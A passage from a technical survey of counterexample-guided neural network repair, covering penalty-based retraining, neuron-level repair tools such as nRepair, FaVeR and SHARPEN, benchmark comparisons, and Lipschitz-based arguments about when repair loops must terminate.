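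Binary search then narrows down the smallest workable δ. In this example the verifier would find a repair at δ = 1 and δ = 0.5, rule one out at 0.25, and find one at 0.375. The search converges to 2/7, or about 0.286, which is less than a third of the change the output layer needs. The repair is guaranteed to correct every listed counterexample, and no smaller change to the repaired layer would do so, up to the precision of the binary search.

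The method also takes a lot of computation. The verifier needs one copy of the new network for each counterexample, all sharing the same weight changes, and verification time can grow exponentially with network size. Every repair step adds to the counterexamples, so each removal is harder than the last. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* later presented 3M-DNN, a tool for repairs that span several layers.

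### Retraining on relabelled counterexamples

The simplest approach is to add each counterexample to the training data with a correct label and train again, as Pulina and Tacchella did in 2010. The correct label is often obvious for a classifier, but if a network outputs several numbers, there may be infinitely many allowed outputs, and someone has to choose one as the label.

Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), replace each violating output with the closest allowed one. In their example, a network must not give a positive output for any input of zero or less, but it outputs 10 at −3. The closest allowed output is 0, so they add the pair (−3, 0) to the training data. When the network has several outputs, they use a quadratic program to find the closest allowed combination. They then create 20 more pairs from each corrected pair by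 adding random noise, and keep those that satisfy the property.

The experiments concern a robot that shares a room with people and animals. A network takes 28 facts about the scene and scores how appropriate each of eight actions is. It is trained on a dataset of 11,050 scenes that people had rated. The first property requires mopping the floor to have the lowest score whenever a child is within 0.6 metres. About 1.5% of the original data violate this property, so fitting the data conflicts with satisfying it.

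In each pass, Gurobi supplied up to 50 counterexamples, and training restarted from random weights. The team tried five small architectures with three learning rates each, and all 15 runs ended with a proof. Each run took 16 to 65 passes and lasted from 14 minutes to two and a half hours. Training usually took far longer than verification. Test error was 0.059 to 0.066 at the start and 0.061 to 0.067 at the end.

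Of the 15 final errors, 12 are 0.066 or 0.067, whatever the architecture. The repair may have lost very little accuracy, but networks that had learned to give almost the same scores in every scene could produce the same pattern. Zavatteri and colleagues give no error for a constant prediction, so their figures don't show which explanation is right.

The second property compares two scenes and requires that mopping near a person never score higher than mopping near an animal. Most runs needed fewer than a dozen passes, but one took 136 passes and more than 14 hours, and its error rose from 0.06 to 0.161.

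The retrained network may still get a relabelled counterexample wrong, because the counterexample is only one data point among thousands. Its new label, the nearest allowed output, also lies on the boundary of what the property permits, so a small error in the wrong direction leaves the violation in place.

### SpecRepair's penalty method

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also retrain, but they put the violations into the training loss instead of the data. Each counterexample xᵢ has a penalty weight μᵢ, and the removal step runs as follows:

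```
μᵢ ← 1 for every counterexample xᵢ
while g(θ, xᵢ) < 0 for some i
    θ ← result of training, from the current θ, on
        J(θ) + sum of μᵢ · max(0, −g(θ, xᵢ)) over all i
    μᵢ ← 2μᵢ for every i with g(θ, xᵢ) < 0
```

J is the original training loss. The term max(0, −g) equals the size of the violation when there is one, and zero otherwise. Once a counterexample is corrected, it therefore adds nothing to the loss, but the penalty returns if later training reintroduces the violation. Counterexamples don't need labels, because g defines which outputs are acceptable and training can arrive at any of them.

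The earlier one-weight network, net_θ(x) = θ − x, is simple enough to work through two rounds by hand. The counterexample is x = 1, where g = θ − 1. The original weight is 0, and the cost is now θ² instead of |θ|.

In the first round μ is 1, so training minimises θ² + max(0, 1 − θ). Below θ = 1 the slope is 2θ − 1, so the minimum is at θ = 0.5, where θ² is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.5. Removing the violation completely would raise the total from 0.75 to 1, so training stops halfway. The constraint is still violated (g = −0.5), so the penalty weight μ doubles.

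In the second round, training minimises θ² + 2·max(0, 1 − θ). The slope is now 2θ − 2 below θ = 1, so the objective decreases up to that point. Beyond it the penalty is zero and only θ² remains, which increases. The minimum is therefore exactly θ = 1, where g = 0, and the removal step ends.

If the list had also contained x = 0.3, the first round would still have given a weight of 0.5. At this weight, x = 0.3 is no longer a violation, so only the penalty weight for x = 1 would have doubled.

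A still larger μ would leave the result at θ = 1, which is an advantage of a penalty proportional to the violation. With a squared penalty, μ(1 − θ)², the minimum would be at θ = μ/(1 + μ). This is below 1 however large μ is, so the counterexample would never be fully removed.

With a deep network, training finds a local minimum at best and rarely lands exactly on a kink. If it stops at g = −0.001, the penalty weight doubles again. After many doublings, the penalties can outweigh J so heavily that training does little to preserve accuracy. If the rounds end, every listed counterexample is corrected, but nothing ensures that they end or that J is as low as possible. A later section covers removal steps that fail.

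### The margin at each counterexample

As published, SpecRepair requires no margin. A counterexample counts as removed as soon as its output is allowed, so g = 0 is enough. In the example above, the repaired network is exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the property.

Such a result is fragile. A rounding error in the verifier can turn zero into a tiny negative number. In a network with several layers, inputs right next to the corrected counterexample may still have slightly negative values, and the next search will find one of them.

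A margin τ guards against both problems by requiring g(θ, xᵢ) ≥ τ at the listed counterexamples, while the search still looks for inputs where g is below zero. The penalty method then replaces max(0, −g) with max(0, τ − g) and continues until g reaches τ at every listed counterexample. With τ = 0.1, the one-weight example needs a third round. The first two rounds again give θ = 0.5 and θ = 1, and the third, with μ = 4, gives θ = 1.1, which raises the objective from 1 to 1.21.

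The drawback of a margin is the extra cost. A large margin can also make the removal problem unsolvable even when the original problem has a solution. But a margin limits the total number of counterexamples the loop can collect, for reasons given in the next section.

### Changing only a few neurons

Retraining moves every weight in the network. Several groups instead try to find the neurons most responsible for a violation and change only those.

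Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, split the input set into smaller boxes and repair each box separately. Their tool, nRepair, first runs a verifier on each box. Where the property fails, it takes one counterexample and defines a loss that measures the violation. For φ2, the loss is the share of the total that clear of conflict receives after an exponential rescaling of the five scores. The tool then computes the gradient of this loss with respect to every neuron's output, selects the neuron with the steepest gradient, and replaces its output with a constant:

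```
new output = old output − η · gradient
```

Here η is a step size. If the verifier still can't prove the property for the box, the tool picks a neuron again. It may change up to 5% of the neurons, each up to 50 times.

The result is a collection of networks, one per faulty box, and a gate that sends each input to the right one. Inputs outside the faulty boxes still go to the original network, so their outputs don't change. However, the combined function can jump where two boxes meet, and no objective J keeps the new outputs close to the old ones.

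Across 36 ACAS Xu cases, Dong and colleagues report repairing an average of 98.46% of the boxes, with every box repaired in 32 cases. On average, a repair changed about three of the 300 neurons and took six minutes, almost all of it spent on verification. They suggest raising an alarm whenever an input falls inside a box that the tool failed to repair.

The gate was essential for large networks. After repair around one image, the smallest digit classifier kept an average of 98.7% of its original accuracy on ordinary test images, but the largest kept only 65.5%.

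Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues, in *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* (2025), select which neurons to repair so that a network's decisions are fair. Their tool, FaVeR, checks individual fairness, which requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race or age, receive the same decision. A counterexample is a pair of inputs, x and x′, that violates this requirement. In the experiments, the unprotected attributes could also differ by up to 0.01.

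FaVeR scores each neuron by how much its output differs between x and x′. It selects the neurons whose scores are at least halfway between the lowest and highest, and works backwards from the output layer. If a selected neuron has score S, each incoming weight W changes by −ηλS·|W|, where η and λ are small constants. The tool then measures accuracy and undoes the change if accuracy has fallen by more than the 2% tolerance.

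Fayyazi and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small update always narrows the gap between the outputs for x and x′, but their proof assumes that raising any incoming weight of a selected neuron widens this gap. A high score does not ensure that. For example, if the output is a hidden value multiplied by a weight of −1, and the hidden value is 1 for x and 0 for x′, the outputs are −1 and 0. The update lowers the weight to, say, −1.1, which widens the gap from 1 to 1.1. The evidence for the rule is therefore mainly experimental.

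The procedure always stops, because it changes each neuron at most once. Fayyazi and colleagues stop it when the network is fair or when no neurons are left to change. In the second case, the network may still be unfair.

The gradient-based methods so far need a violation measure that changes smoothly with the weights. Many faults have no such measure. For example, the share of inputs on which a hidden trigger fools a network stays constant under small weight changes and then jumps. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, avoid gradients in the repair itself. Their tool, SHARPEN, first estimates how much each layer and then each neuron contributes to the wrong output. It does this by approximating Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. To repair a network with a hidden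 trigger, SHARPEN compares these contributions with those in a clean network and selects the neurons where they differ most.

An evolution strategy called CMA-ES then searches for new values. It draws a batch of candidate changes from a normal distribution, tests each one, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best. It also stretches the distribution in the directions of changes that work well together. The search becomes impractical with too many variables, so the selection comes first.

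Sun and colleagues tested SHARPEN on hidden triggers, adversarial attacks and unfairness. On a score that combines repair and accuracy, it beat the best earlier tools by up to 10.56%, 5.78% and 11.82% respectively, and accuracy typically fell by less than 2%. They measured repair by the violation rate on test inputs, which proves nothing about other inputs, so a repair loop would still need a verifier after SHARPEN.

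The table compares what the methods need, what they change and what holds once the removal step has succeeded.

| Method | What goes in | What changes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavatteri and colleagues | training data, relabelled counterexamples | all weights, from a fresh start | none before verification |
| Bauer-Marquart and colleagues | training data or sampled outputs, counterexamples | all weights | listed counterexamples corrected |
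| Goldberger and colleagues | network and counterexamples | one layer | listed counterexamples corrected by the smallest change |
| Dong and colleagues | one counterexample per box | outputs of a few neurons, separately for each box | property holds throughout the box |
| Fayyazi and colleagues | pairs of inputs, data to measure accuracy | weights into sensitive neurons | accuracy within tolerance |
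| Sun and colleagues | faulty and normal inputs | selected neurons or filters | none over a region |

### SpecRepair against its early rivals

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with nRepair, Goldberger's method and DL2, a 2019 tool that adds logical constraints to the training loss but does not verify the result. The ACAS Xu test had 36 cases, 33 of them on φ2, and a three-hour limit. Accuracy means agreement with the original network's advice on uniformly sampled inputs.

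| Tool | Repaired | Median accuracy | Median runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| Goldberger and colleagues | 0 | – | out of time |

All 28 of SpecRepair's successes were on property φ2. It failed on the two cases with other single properties and on one that combined five properties. Six of its eight failures were timeouts, and in the other two the verifier ERAN returned no result. The median runtime is uncertain, since a second table in the paper gives it as 300 seconds.

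nRepair was much faster and repaired one more case, but it changed the advice far more often. Its scores moved by a median of 1,996, against 0.1 for SpecRepair. This fits the design of the two methods, because SpecRepair's cost J holds the scores in place and nRepair has no such term. Dong and colleagues had measured a much better agreement of 97.5% for their own tool. They sampled inputs from the region that the property covers and left out those where the original network was wrong, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

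The image tests used local robustness with a radius of 0.03, for 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST classifier had already been trained to be robust and was 97.8% accurate before repair. The classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, was only 58.6% accurate.

| Tool and dataset | Repaired | Median accuracy | Median runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair, MNIST | 100 | 96.0% | 164 s |
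| nRepair, MNIST | 84 | 97.3% | 36 s |
| DL2, MNIST | 10 | 91.9% | 18,839 s |
| SpecRepair, CIFAR-10 | 88 | 69.6% | 4,270 s |
| DL2, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 61.8% | 26,724 s |

DL2's runtimes are so long partly because they are sums over five settings. The median accuracies include only the cases that each tool repaired, so they are for different sets of networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose after repair, probably because the removal step also trains the network further and the original network had room to improve.

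Some MNIST repairs left accuracy well below the median. In the worst case, making the network robust around one image cut accuracy to 69.3% with SpecRepair and 59.9% with nRepair. When repairing several images together, SpecRepair succeeded with all ten groups of ten images, at a median accuracy of 93.1%, and with three of four groups of 25, at 93.5%. nRepair failed on every group.

These results are out of date, mainly because verifiers are now much faster. On ACAS Xu, the median time was 265 seconds for verification and 13 seconds for changing the weights, so many of the timeouts would probably disappear with today's verifiers. On MNIST, changing the weights took 161 of the 164 seconds, so a faster verifier would hardly help.

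DL2's hundred successes on CIFAR-10 also show that a loop is not always necessary, since DL2 trains against violations without using a verifier's counterexamples. Newer methods challenge the point-by-point approach more directly by constraining whole regions during repair, and a later section compares them.

### FaVeR's results on fairness

The more recent FaVeR experiments used 26 small classifiers, with 10 to 900 neurons, for bank marketing, income, credit and reoffending data. FaVeR's verifier proved three fair before any repair. FaVeR repaired the other 23, and its verifier confirmed each repair. Accuracy fell by at most 2.3 percentage points, and the repairs took 0.2 to 140 seconds.

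Fayyazi and colleagues compared FaVeR with REGLO, a 2024 method that computes small weight changes with a convex program:

| Data | FaVeR: repaired, accuracy, time | REGLO: repaired, accuracy, time |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 100%, 87.1%, 26 s | 60%, 27.9%, 36 s |
| German credit | 100%, 69.3%, 30 s | 100%, 69.3%, 2 s |
| Income | 100%, 80.1%, 15 s | 100%, 63.0%, 15 s |

FaVeR keeps far more accuracy on two of the datasets, but accuracy alone can be misleading. All five German credit networks ended at exactly 69.33% accuracy, including one that started there and never needed repair. All five also gave both applicants the same answer in every sampled pair of similar applicants. A network that gives every applicant the same answer would produce these results, and it would be fair but useless for telling applicants apart. Four of the five bank marketing networks likewise ended at exactly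 86.88%.

One repaired income network still gave different answers on 5.3% of sampled pairs of similar people, although it had passed verification for fairness. The sampling presumably counted people as similar even when they differed by more than 0.01, the largest difference the proof covers. The later *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the network's outputs over a whole set of similar people instead of correcting individual pairs.

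## Why correcting one point also corrects its neighbourhood

The removal step corrects a finite list of inputs, but a successful repair holds for infinitely many. This is partly because the network's output is continuous, so raising g well above zero at one input also raises it above zero at nearby inputs. The steepness of g determines how far this effect extends, and that distance limits how many counterexamples the loop can collect.

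### How far one correction reaches

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r never changes its value by more than L·r. For g, with the weights θ held fixed, this means

```
|g(θ, x) − g(θ, x′)| ≤ L · (distance from x to x′)
```

for any two inputs x and x′ in X. Distance here is the largest difference in any single coordinate, as in local robustness. For fixed weights, every ReLU network has such a constant, because it consists of finitely many linear pieces and the steepest of them sets L.

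Suppose the removal step has raised g to at least τ at a counterexample. At a distance r from it, g is at least τ − L·r, which is zero or more when r is at most τ/L. With L = 10 and τ = 0.1, the corrected neighbourhood has a radius of 0.01. If the network has one input between 0 and 1, this neighbourhood covers 2% of the range. With five such inputs, it is a box with sides of 0.02 and covers about three billionths of the input volume.

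Without a margin, violations can remain arbitrarily close to the repaired point, but they must be shallow. At a distance r from the point, g is at least −L·r, so no violation deeper than ε exists within ε/L of it. A loop with a tolerance of ε searches only for inputs where g is below −ε, so it can ignore everything inside that radius. With both a margin τ and a tolerance ε, the radius is (τ + ε)/L.

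The inequality also implies that if g is −v at some input, every input closer than v/L violates the property too. The small network of Goldberger and colleagues has g = −4 at the input (3, 4), and its L is 6, so all inputs closer than 2/3 to (3, 4) are also counterexamples. A removal step that corrects (3, 4) has to change the output on inputs all around it.

The protected distance depends only on the ratio of τ to L. Multiplying g by ten gives an equally valid satisfaction function for the same property, but it also multiplies L by ten, so a margin of 0.1 then protects only a tenth of the distance it did before. A margin can therefore be interpreted only relative to the scale of the network's scores.

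A similar radius appears in work on controllers that must meet a specification whatever their surroundings do. *Tunable Reactive Synthesis for Lipschitz-Bounded Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a continuous version of rock, paper, scissors, in which every number from 0 up to 1 means rock, from 1 up to 2 paper, and from 2 up to 3 scissors. A loop that discards one losing number at a time never finishes, because infinitely many other numbers mean the same move. With a Lipschitz bound, one failed pair of moves rules out a ball of similar pairs, with a radius proportional to the margin by which the specification failed or held.

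### Counting counterexamples in the input space

Suppose one value of L holds for all the weights the loop visits, and every removal step succeeds with margin τ. When the search finds a new counterexample, g is negative there but, for the same weights, at least τ at every earlier counterexample. These values differ by more than τ, so the new counterexample lies more than τ/L away from all earlier ones.

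A bounded box can hold only a limited number of counterexamples that are all more than τ/L apart. If we divide a unit box into cells with sides of τ/L, two points in the same cell are at most τ/L apart, so each cell contains at most one counterexample. In the example with L = 10 and τ = 0.1, there are 100 cells along each side, so the loop can collect at most 100^d counterexamples for a network with d inputs. This limit is 100 for one input and 10^10 for five.

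A tolerance helps in the same way as a margin, provided the search returns inputs where g is below −ε. The table shows the bounds for L = 10.

| Margin τ | Tolerance ε | Least distance between counterexamples | Most counterexamples, 1 input | Most counterexamples, 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 50 | 3 × 10^8 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 10^10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10^15 |
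| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 10^25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

A margin and a tolerance have the same effect on the count, but a loop with a margin ends with g at zero or more everywhere, whereas a loop with a tolerance may leave violations of up to ε. To rule out these violations, one can subtract ε from g and run the loop with tolerance ε on the stricter function, which is the same as running it with margin ε on the original.

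The derivation doesn't depend on the depth of the violation, so it holds for any counterexample, whether it comes from an optimal verifier, an early-exit verifier or a falsifier. In the one-weight network, net_θ(x) = θ − x, L is 1. With a margin of 0.1, the loop can collect at most ten counterexamples between 0 and 1, whichever ones the search returns. Boetius and colleagues use the same network without a margin to prove that an early-exit verifier can keep the loop running forever.

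*Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) addresses a similar question in program synthesis. It compares arbitrary counterexamples with minimal ones, meaning the lowest in some chosen ordering, and proves that the loop can solve the same synthesis problems with either. The result doesn't cover the number of steps, which may still differ.

The bound is finite but far too large to be a useful forecast. At two seconds per search, 10^10 searches would take more than 600 years. The bound is even larger for images. A local robustness box with radius 0.03 has sides of 0.06, so with L = 10 and τ = 0.1 it spans six cells along each pixel's dimension. An image with 784 pixels then gives 6^784 cells, or about 10^610. However, a margin of 0.3 at the centre of this box would correct the whole box in one step.

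The margins in published experiments are much smaller. Boetius and colleagues ran SpecRepair's removal step with a margin of 0.0001 in their 2023 comparison of search methods. They used a margin of 0.01 to guard against rounding errors when repairing linear regression models by quadratic programming.

### What a margin costs

Doubling the margin divides the bound by 2^d, or by 32 for a network with five inputs, but it can also raise the cost J. For convex problems, Schmid and Poursanidis (2021) prove in *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* that the extra cost is at most proportional to the margin, provided that J has a Lipschitz constant and some solution satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

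They also show by example that this can fail without convexity, and the small network of Goldberger and colleagues fails in the same way. The smallest first-layer repair at (3, 4) changes two weights by 2/7 each, which switches off the second hidden neuron and raises g to exactly zero. Changing the weights further has no effect at first, because a switched-off neuron stays at zero. To make g positive, the repair must switch on the first hidden neuron, which receives −5 on this input. That requires changing at least one weight by more than 5/7. Requiring any positive margin, however small, therefore raises the smallest change from 2/7 to more than 5/7.

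### Counting steps in the weight space

A second counting argument applies to the weights instead of the inputs. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) uses it for a general loop that alternates between optimisation and a search for the worst case. Despite the title, the argument does not need convexity, which only makes the optimisation step tractable.

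Let G be a Lipschitz constant for g with respect to the weights, valid for every input in X. Suppose all n weights the loop visits lie in a ball of radius R, and that the loop continues only while the worst violation exceeds ε. The argument then goes as follows:

1. In some repair step, the weights θ violate the property by more than ε at the counterexample x.
2. All later weights satisfy g ≥ 0 at x, because x stays on the list.
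3. At x, g therefore differs by more than ε between θ and any later weights, so the two weight vectors are more than ε/G apart.
4. Balls of radius ε/(2G) around all the weight vectors visited do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + ε/(2G).

In n dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to the nth power of its radius. Comparing the total volume of the small balls with that of the large one gives

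```
number of steps ≤ (2RG/ε + 1)^n
```

The printed version has RG/V + 1 in the brackets, where V is the tolerance. Mutapcic and Boyd define the small balls as having diameter V/G, but use V/G as the radius when computing the volumes. A case with one weight shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. If R = 1 and V/G = 0.5, the values −1, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 are all more than 0.5 apart, but the printed formula allows only three values. The corrected formula allows five. The error doesn't affect the conclusion that the loop must stop.

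A margin enters this bound the same way it does in the input space, with τ + ε replacing ε. In *Deterministic Global Optimization of Semi-Infinite Programs*, Mitsos also tightens the constraints by a margin and proves, without assuming convexity, that the resulting algorithm terminates.

For neural networks, the weight-space bound is usually much looser than the input-space bound because n, the number of weights, is large. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 13,305 weights. If the expression in brackets equals 100, as in the example for inputs, the weight-space bound is 100^13,305, or 10^26,610, compared with 10^10 for the input-space bound. If the expression were only 2, the weight-space bound would be about 10^4,005. When both sets of assumptions hold, the smaller bound is the one that matters.

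A fully connected network has at least one weight per input, so its weight-space bound has the higher exponent in all but the smallest models. That exponent can be lower if the repair changes only a few weights. For example, if a repair may change only the ten offsets in the output layer of a digit classifier with 784 inputs, n is 10.

### How many steps such loops take

Mutapcic and Boyd found that the loop took far fewer steps than their bound. One of their problems was to choose the weights of 40 antennas so that the array suppresses signals from unwanted directions, even if each antenna is slightly out of position. Each weight is a complex number, so there are 80 real numbers to choose. The loop reached a tolerance of 0.0001 in 20 steps and had found a very good design after ten. With 80 variables, the bound would be about 10^24 steps even if the expression in brackets were only 2.

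These were convex problems, in which the optimisation step finds the true minimum. Neural network repair has no such guarantee, so the figure of a few tens of steps is encouraging but may not hold there. The antenna loop also kept all its counterexamples, as both counting arguments require. In another test with 50 variables, Mutapcic and Boyd kept only the 250 most violated constraints. The loop still converged, but more slowly and erratically.

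*Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2015) combines a counterexample loop with a margin to find control Lyapunov functions. Such a function assigns a number to every state of a physical system, and a controller that keeps lowering this number brings the system to its goal. The paper proves that, with the margin, each failed candidate rules out a ball of similar candidates, so the loop must finish. The worst-case number of steps again grows exponentially with the number of unknown coefficients, but the successful runs took 1 to 36 steps.

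The first version of the method failed on most of the test problems because the solvers kept returning counterexamples and candidates that were close to the previous ones. The method worked once the team asked for violations deeper than a threshold and lowered the threshold only when none existed. The counting argument holds for any counterexample, but a search that returns deep violations can need far fewer counterexamples.

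The exponential growth does occur for some problems and is not just a weakness of the proofs. *Bounding-Focused Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (2023) constructs a problem in which the variables lie in a cube and infinitely many constraints confine them to a ball that leaves out the corners. The objective has its best values at the corners, and each constraint the loop adds can exclude at most one corner. A cube in n dimensions has 2^n corners, so any loop of this kind needs exponentially many constraints to get close to the true optimum, however they are chosen.

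### When repair makes the network steeper

Both counting arguments require a constant that stays valid while the weights change. The basic loop does not ensure this, because a removal step can correct a point by adding a narrow spike.

Suppose a property has one input between 0 and 1, and g is −1 everywhere. Three ReLU neurons can add a tent-shaped bump to the output. If the bump is 1.1 high at the counterexample, g rises to 0.1 there and the removal step succeeds with a margin of 0.1. If the bump extends 0.11 to each side, its slope is 10 and g is zero or more within 0.01 of the counterexample. If it extends only 0.011 to each side, the margin is still 0.1, but the slope is 100 and the corrected radius shrinks to 0.001.

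If each new bump were twice as steep as the one before, the corrected stretches would have lengths of 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and so on, and their sum would never exceed 0.04. The loop could add bumps forever and leave at least 96% of the inputs in violation. The example shows that the counting argument fails if L can grow without limit. It doesn't prove that real loops run forever, because adding bumps forever would require ever more neurons, and a network of fixed size can form only a limited number of separate bumps.

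Minimising J may even favour narrow spikes. If J is the training loss, a spike that covers no training examples leaves it unchanged, whereas a broad correction might change the output on examples that were already right. If J is instead the distance from the original weights, minimising it discourages steep spikes to some extent, because a steep slope needs large weights somewhere in the network.

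Repairs can also increase the gradient far from the points they correct. In *REGLO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues describe this problem for global robustness, which requires that a small change to any input in a region change the output by no more than a set amount. They prove that if two nearby inputs violate this requirement, the gradient is steep somewhere between them. Their 2024 method therefore searches for steep places and flattens them by changing only the output layer. But the new weights may increase the gradient elsewhere and create new violations, which the team calls side effects.

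Outside the repaired areas, they bound the output difference between the two inputs by the permitted amount plus 2L‖Δθ‖‖X‖. Here L is the Lipschitz constant of all layers before the last, ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the weight change and ‖X‖ is the size of the largest input. Halving the weight change halves the possible side effect under this bound, so small changes are preferable. However, the derivation assumes that the hidden layers output zero when every input is zero, which is generally false for networks with offsets.

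### Estimating L

Using the radius τ/L requires an upper bound on L. The simplest one comes from the weights of each layer. A layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its weight matrix W. If no entry of the layer's input z changes by more than r, no entry of Wz + b changes by more than r times this norm. The ReLU never increases a difference, because max(0, a) and max(0, b) are at most as far apart as a and b. The product of all the layers' norms is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the network's scores.

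The difference between two scores can change twice as fast as either score, which adds a factor of 2. Taking the smallest or largest of several such differences doesn't increase the constant. For local robustness and for φ2, this gives

```
L ≤ 2 · (norm of layer 1) · (norm of layer 2) · ... · (norm of the last layer)
```

The bound on L is loose for the small network of Goldberger and colleagues. The first layer has rows (1, −2) and (2, −1) and a norm of 3. The output layer has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and a norm of 2. The bound is therefore 2 · 3 · 2 = 12, twice the true value of 6.

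The formula treats both hidden neurons as active and adds up their effects on g. But when both are active, their effects partly cancel, so g equals −2x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, and its slope is only 4. The slope of 6 occurs where just one neuron is active. In a deeper network, the errors multiply. An ACAS Xu network has seven layers of weights, so the bound would be 128 times too large if each layer contributed a factor of 2.

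A mixed-integer program can find the steepest linear piece of a ReLU network exactly, and Fu and colleagues use one to locate areas to repair. Solving the program takes a lot of computation as networks grow, and it has to be solved again whenever the weights change.

Their experiments also show how uncertain estimates of steepness can be. For one class of images in a traffic sign classifier, they asked how much the output could change when the input changed by at most 1/255, which is one brightness step of a pixel. Their verifier gave an upper bound of 232.3, while the largest change that gradient search found was 5.6. The true maximum lies between these two numbers, which differ by a factor of 41.

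Even the lower number, a change of 5.6 over a distance of 1/255, requires a slope of at least 5.6 · 255, or about 1,400. If g were as steep as this output, a margin of 0.1 would guarantee a radius of no more than 0.00007, less than a fiftieth of one brightness step. Digital images store brightness in whole steps, so the guaranteed neighbourhood of an image would contain no other image. To be useful, the margin for this network would have to be far larger.

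### Keeping L bounded

Limiting the weights restores the argument. If the removal step keeps each layer's norm below a fixed value, the product of these values bounds L for all weights the loop can reach, and the input-space count holds with this bound as L. Tighter limits give a smaller L and a larger radius, but they restrict what the network can compute, which may reduce its accuracy or leave the removal step without a solution.

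A repair can also limit the slope directly, as REGLO does. In the traffic sign example, REGLO lowered the verifier's bound on the change from 232.3 to 7.6, and the largest change found by gradient search from 5.6 to 0.2. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 97.4%. For two other classes of signs, accuracy fell to 90.9% and 96.0%. The largest allowed change was 0.5, so the search no longer found violations, but the verifier's bound was still too high to prove that none existed.

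Minimising J can keep the weights bounded without an explicit limit. Suppose J is the distance from the original weights, each removal step finds the true minimum, and some weights θ* satisfy g ≥ τ on all of X. Then θ* meets the constraints of every removal step, whatever counterexamples the list contains, so no step returns weights farther from the original than θ*. All weights within that distance share a bound on the layers' norms and a bound on L. If the input set is also bounded, the loop must stop after finitely many steps with any verifier.

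Goldberger and colleagues' removal step nearly meets these conditions, because it finds almost exactly the smallest change to one layer. If their loop used a margin, and a repair with that margin existed for the chosen layer, the loop would have to finish, though it might take impractically long. Retraining isn't guaranteed to finish, because it may settle in a local minimum and the training loss doesn't keep the weights near their original values. The result doesn't answer the question that Boetius and colleagues posed for bounded input sets, because their version of the loop has no margin.

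### How far repairs reach in practice

A correction is sure to cover inputs within the radius τ/L, but it often reaches much further because each weight affects the output on many inputs. In the one-weight network, correcting x = 1 corrects every input from 0 to 1.

The small network of Goldberger and colleagues gives a more extreme example. One repair for the input (3, 4) sets both weights that lead out of the second hidden neuron to zero. Afterwards g is twice the output of the first hidden neuron, which is never negative, so the repair removes every violation in the plane. It does this even though it has no margin and continuity alone guarantees a radius of zero. A correction that reaches far beyond its counterexample helps inside the property's input set but may harm the classifier outside it. Here, class 2 can no longer score higher than class 1 anywhere, so if some inputs really belong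 to class 2, the repair has damaged the classifier there.

Direct measurements of how far a correction reaches are rare. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) measures how well several tools' repairs generalise when making digit classifiers locally robust. In a test with 50 repair targets and a radius of 0.05, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method scored 44.4%, and the later tool APRNN scored 47.2%. REASSURE, the tool from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), scored 10.8%, as expected, since it confines each repair to one linear piece of the network. The tool from the 2024 paper, which repairs properties instead of individual points, scored 100%.

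More repair targets didn't reliably improve these scores. With 1,000 targets, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method still scored 41.3%, while APRNN fell to 10.9%. These tools performed a single round of repair, whereas a loop would then search for the remaining violations. Even so, the scores suggest that correcting a point often leaves much of its neighbourhood in violation, and that the result depends heavily on the repair method.

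The number of steps that repair loops need is indirect evidence that corrections have a wider effect. In the robot experiments of Zavatteri and colleagues, no run for the first property collected more than 3,250 counterexamples. With the network's 28 inputs between 0 and 1, L = 10 and a margin of 0.1, the input-space bound would be 10^56. The corrections must have affected far more than tiny separate neighbourhoods, partly because each pass retrained the whole network.

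Boetius and colleagues also saw no extremely high step counts, even with the early-exit verifier. If L stayed bounded, their margin of 0.0001 may explain why those runs had to end, but not why they ended so soon. A network with five inputs and L = 10 could still produce up to 10^25 counterexamples.

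## When the loop is proved to stop and when it can run forever

The step limits derived so far require a margin or a tolerance, and a bound on how steep the network can become. The basic loop has no margin or tolerance, so whether it must stop depends on the model, the input set and the counterexamples that the search returns. The results below assume that each removal step finds the lowest objective value its list of counterexamples allows, and that each search finds a violation whenever one exists.

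### A loop that stops has solved the full problem

If the loop stops with a repair, that repair is optimal, because each counterexample-removal step solves a relaxed version of the full problem. The proof by Boetius and colleagues applies to any robust optimisation problem, not only network repair.

The relaxation is also useful while the loop is still running. If θ_N denotes the weights that the removal step returns after N counterexamples, J(θ_N) is a lower bound on the value of J for any repair. This bound never decreases, because the list of counterexamples only grows. It remains valid even if someone interrupts the loop before it finds a repair.

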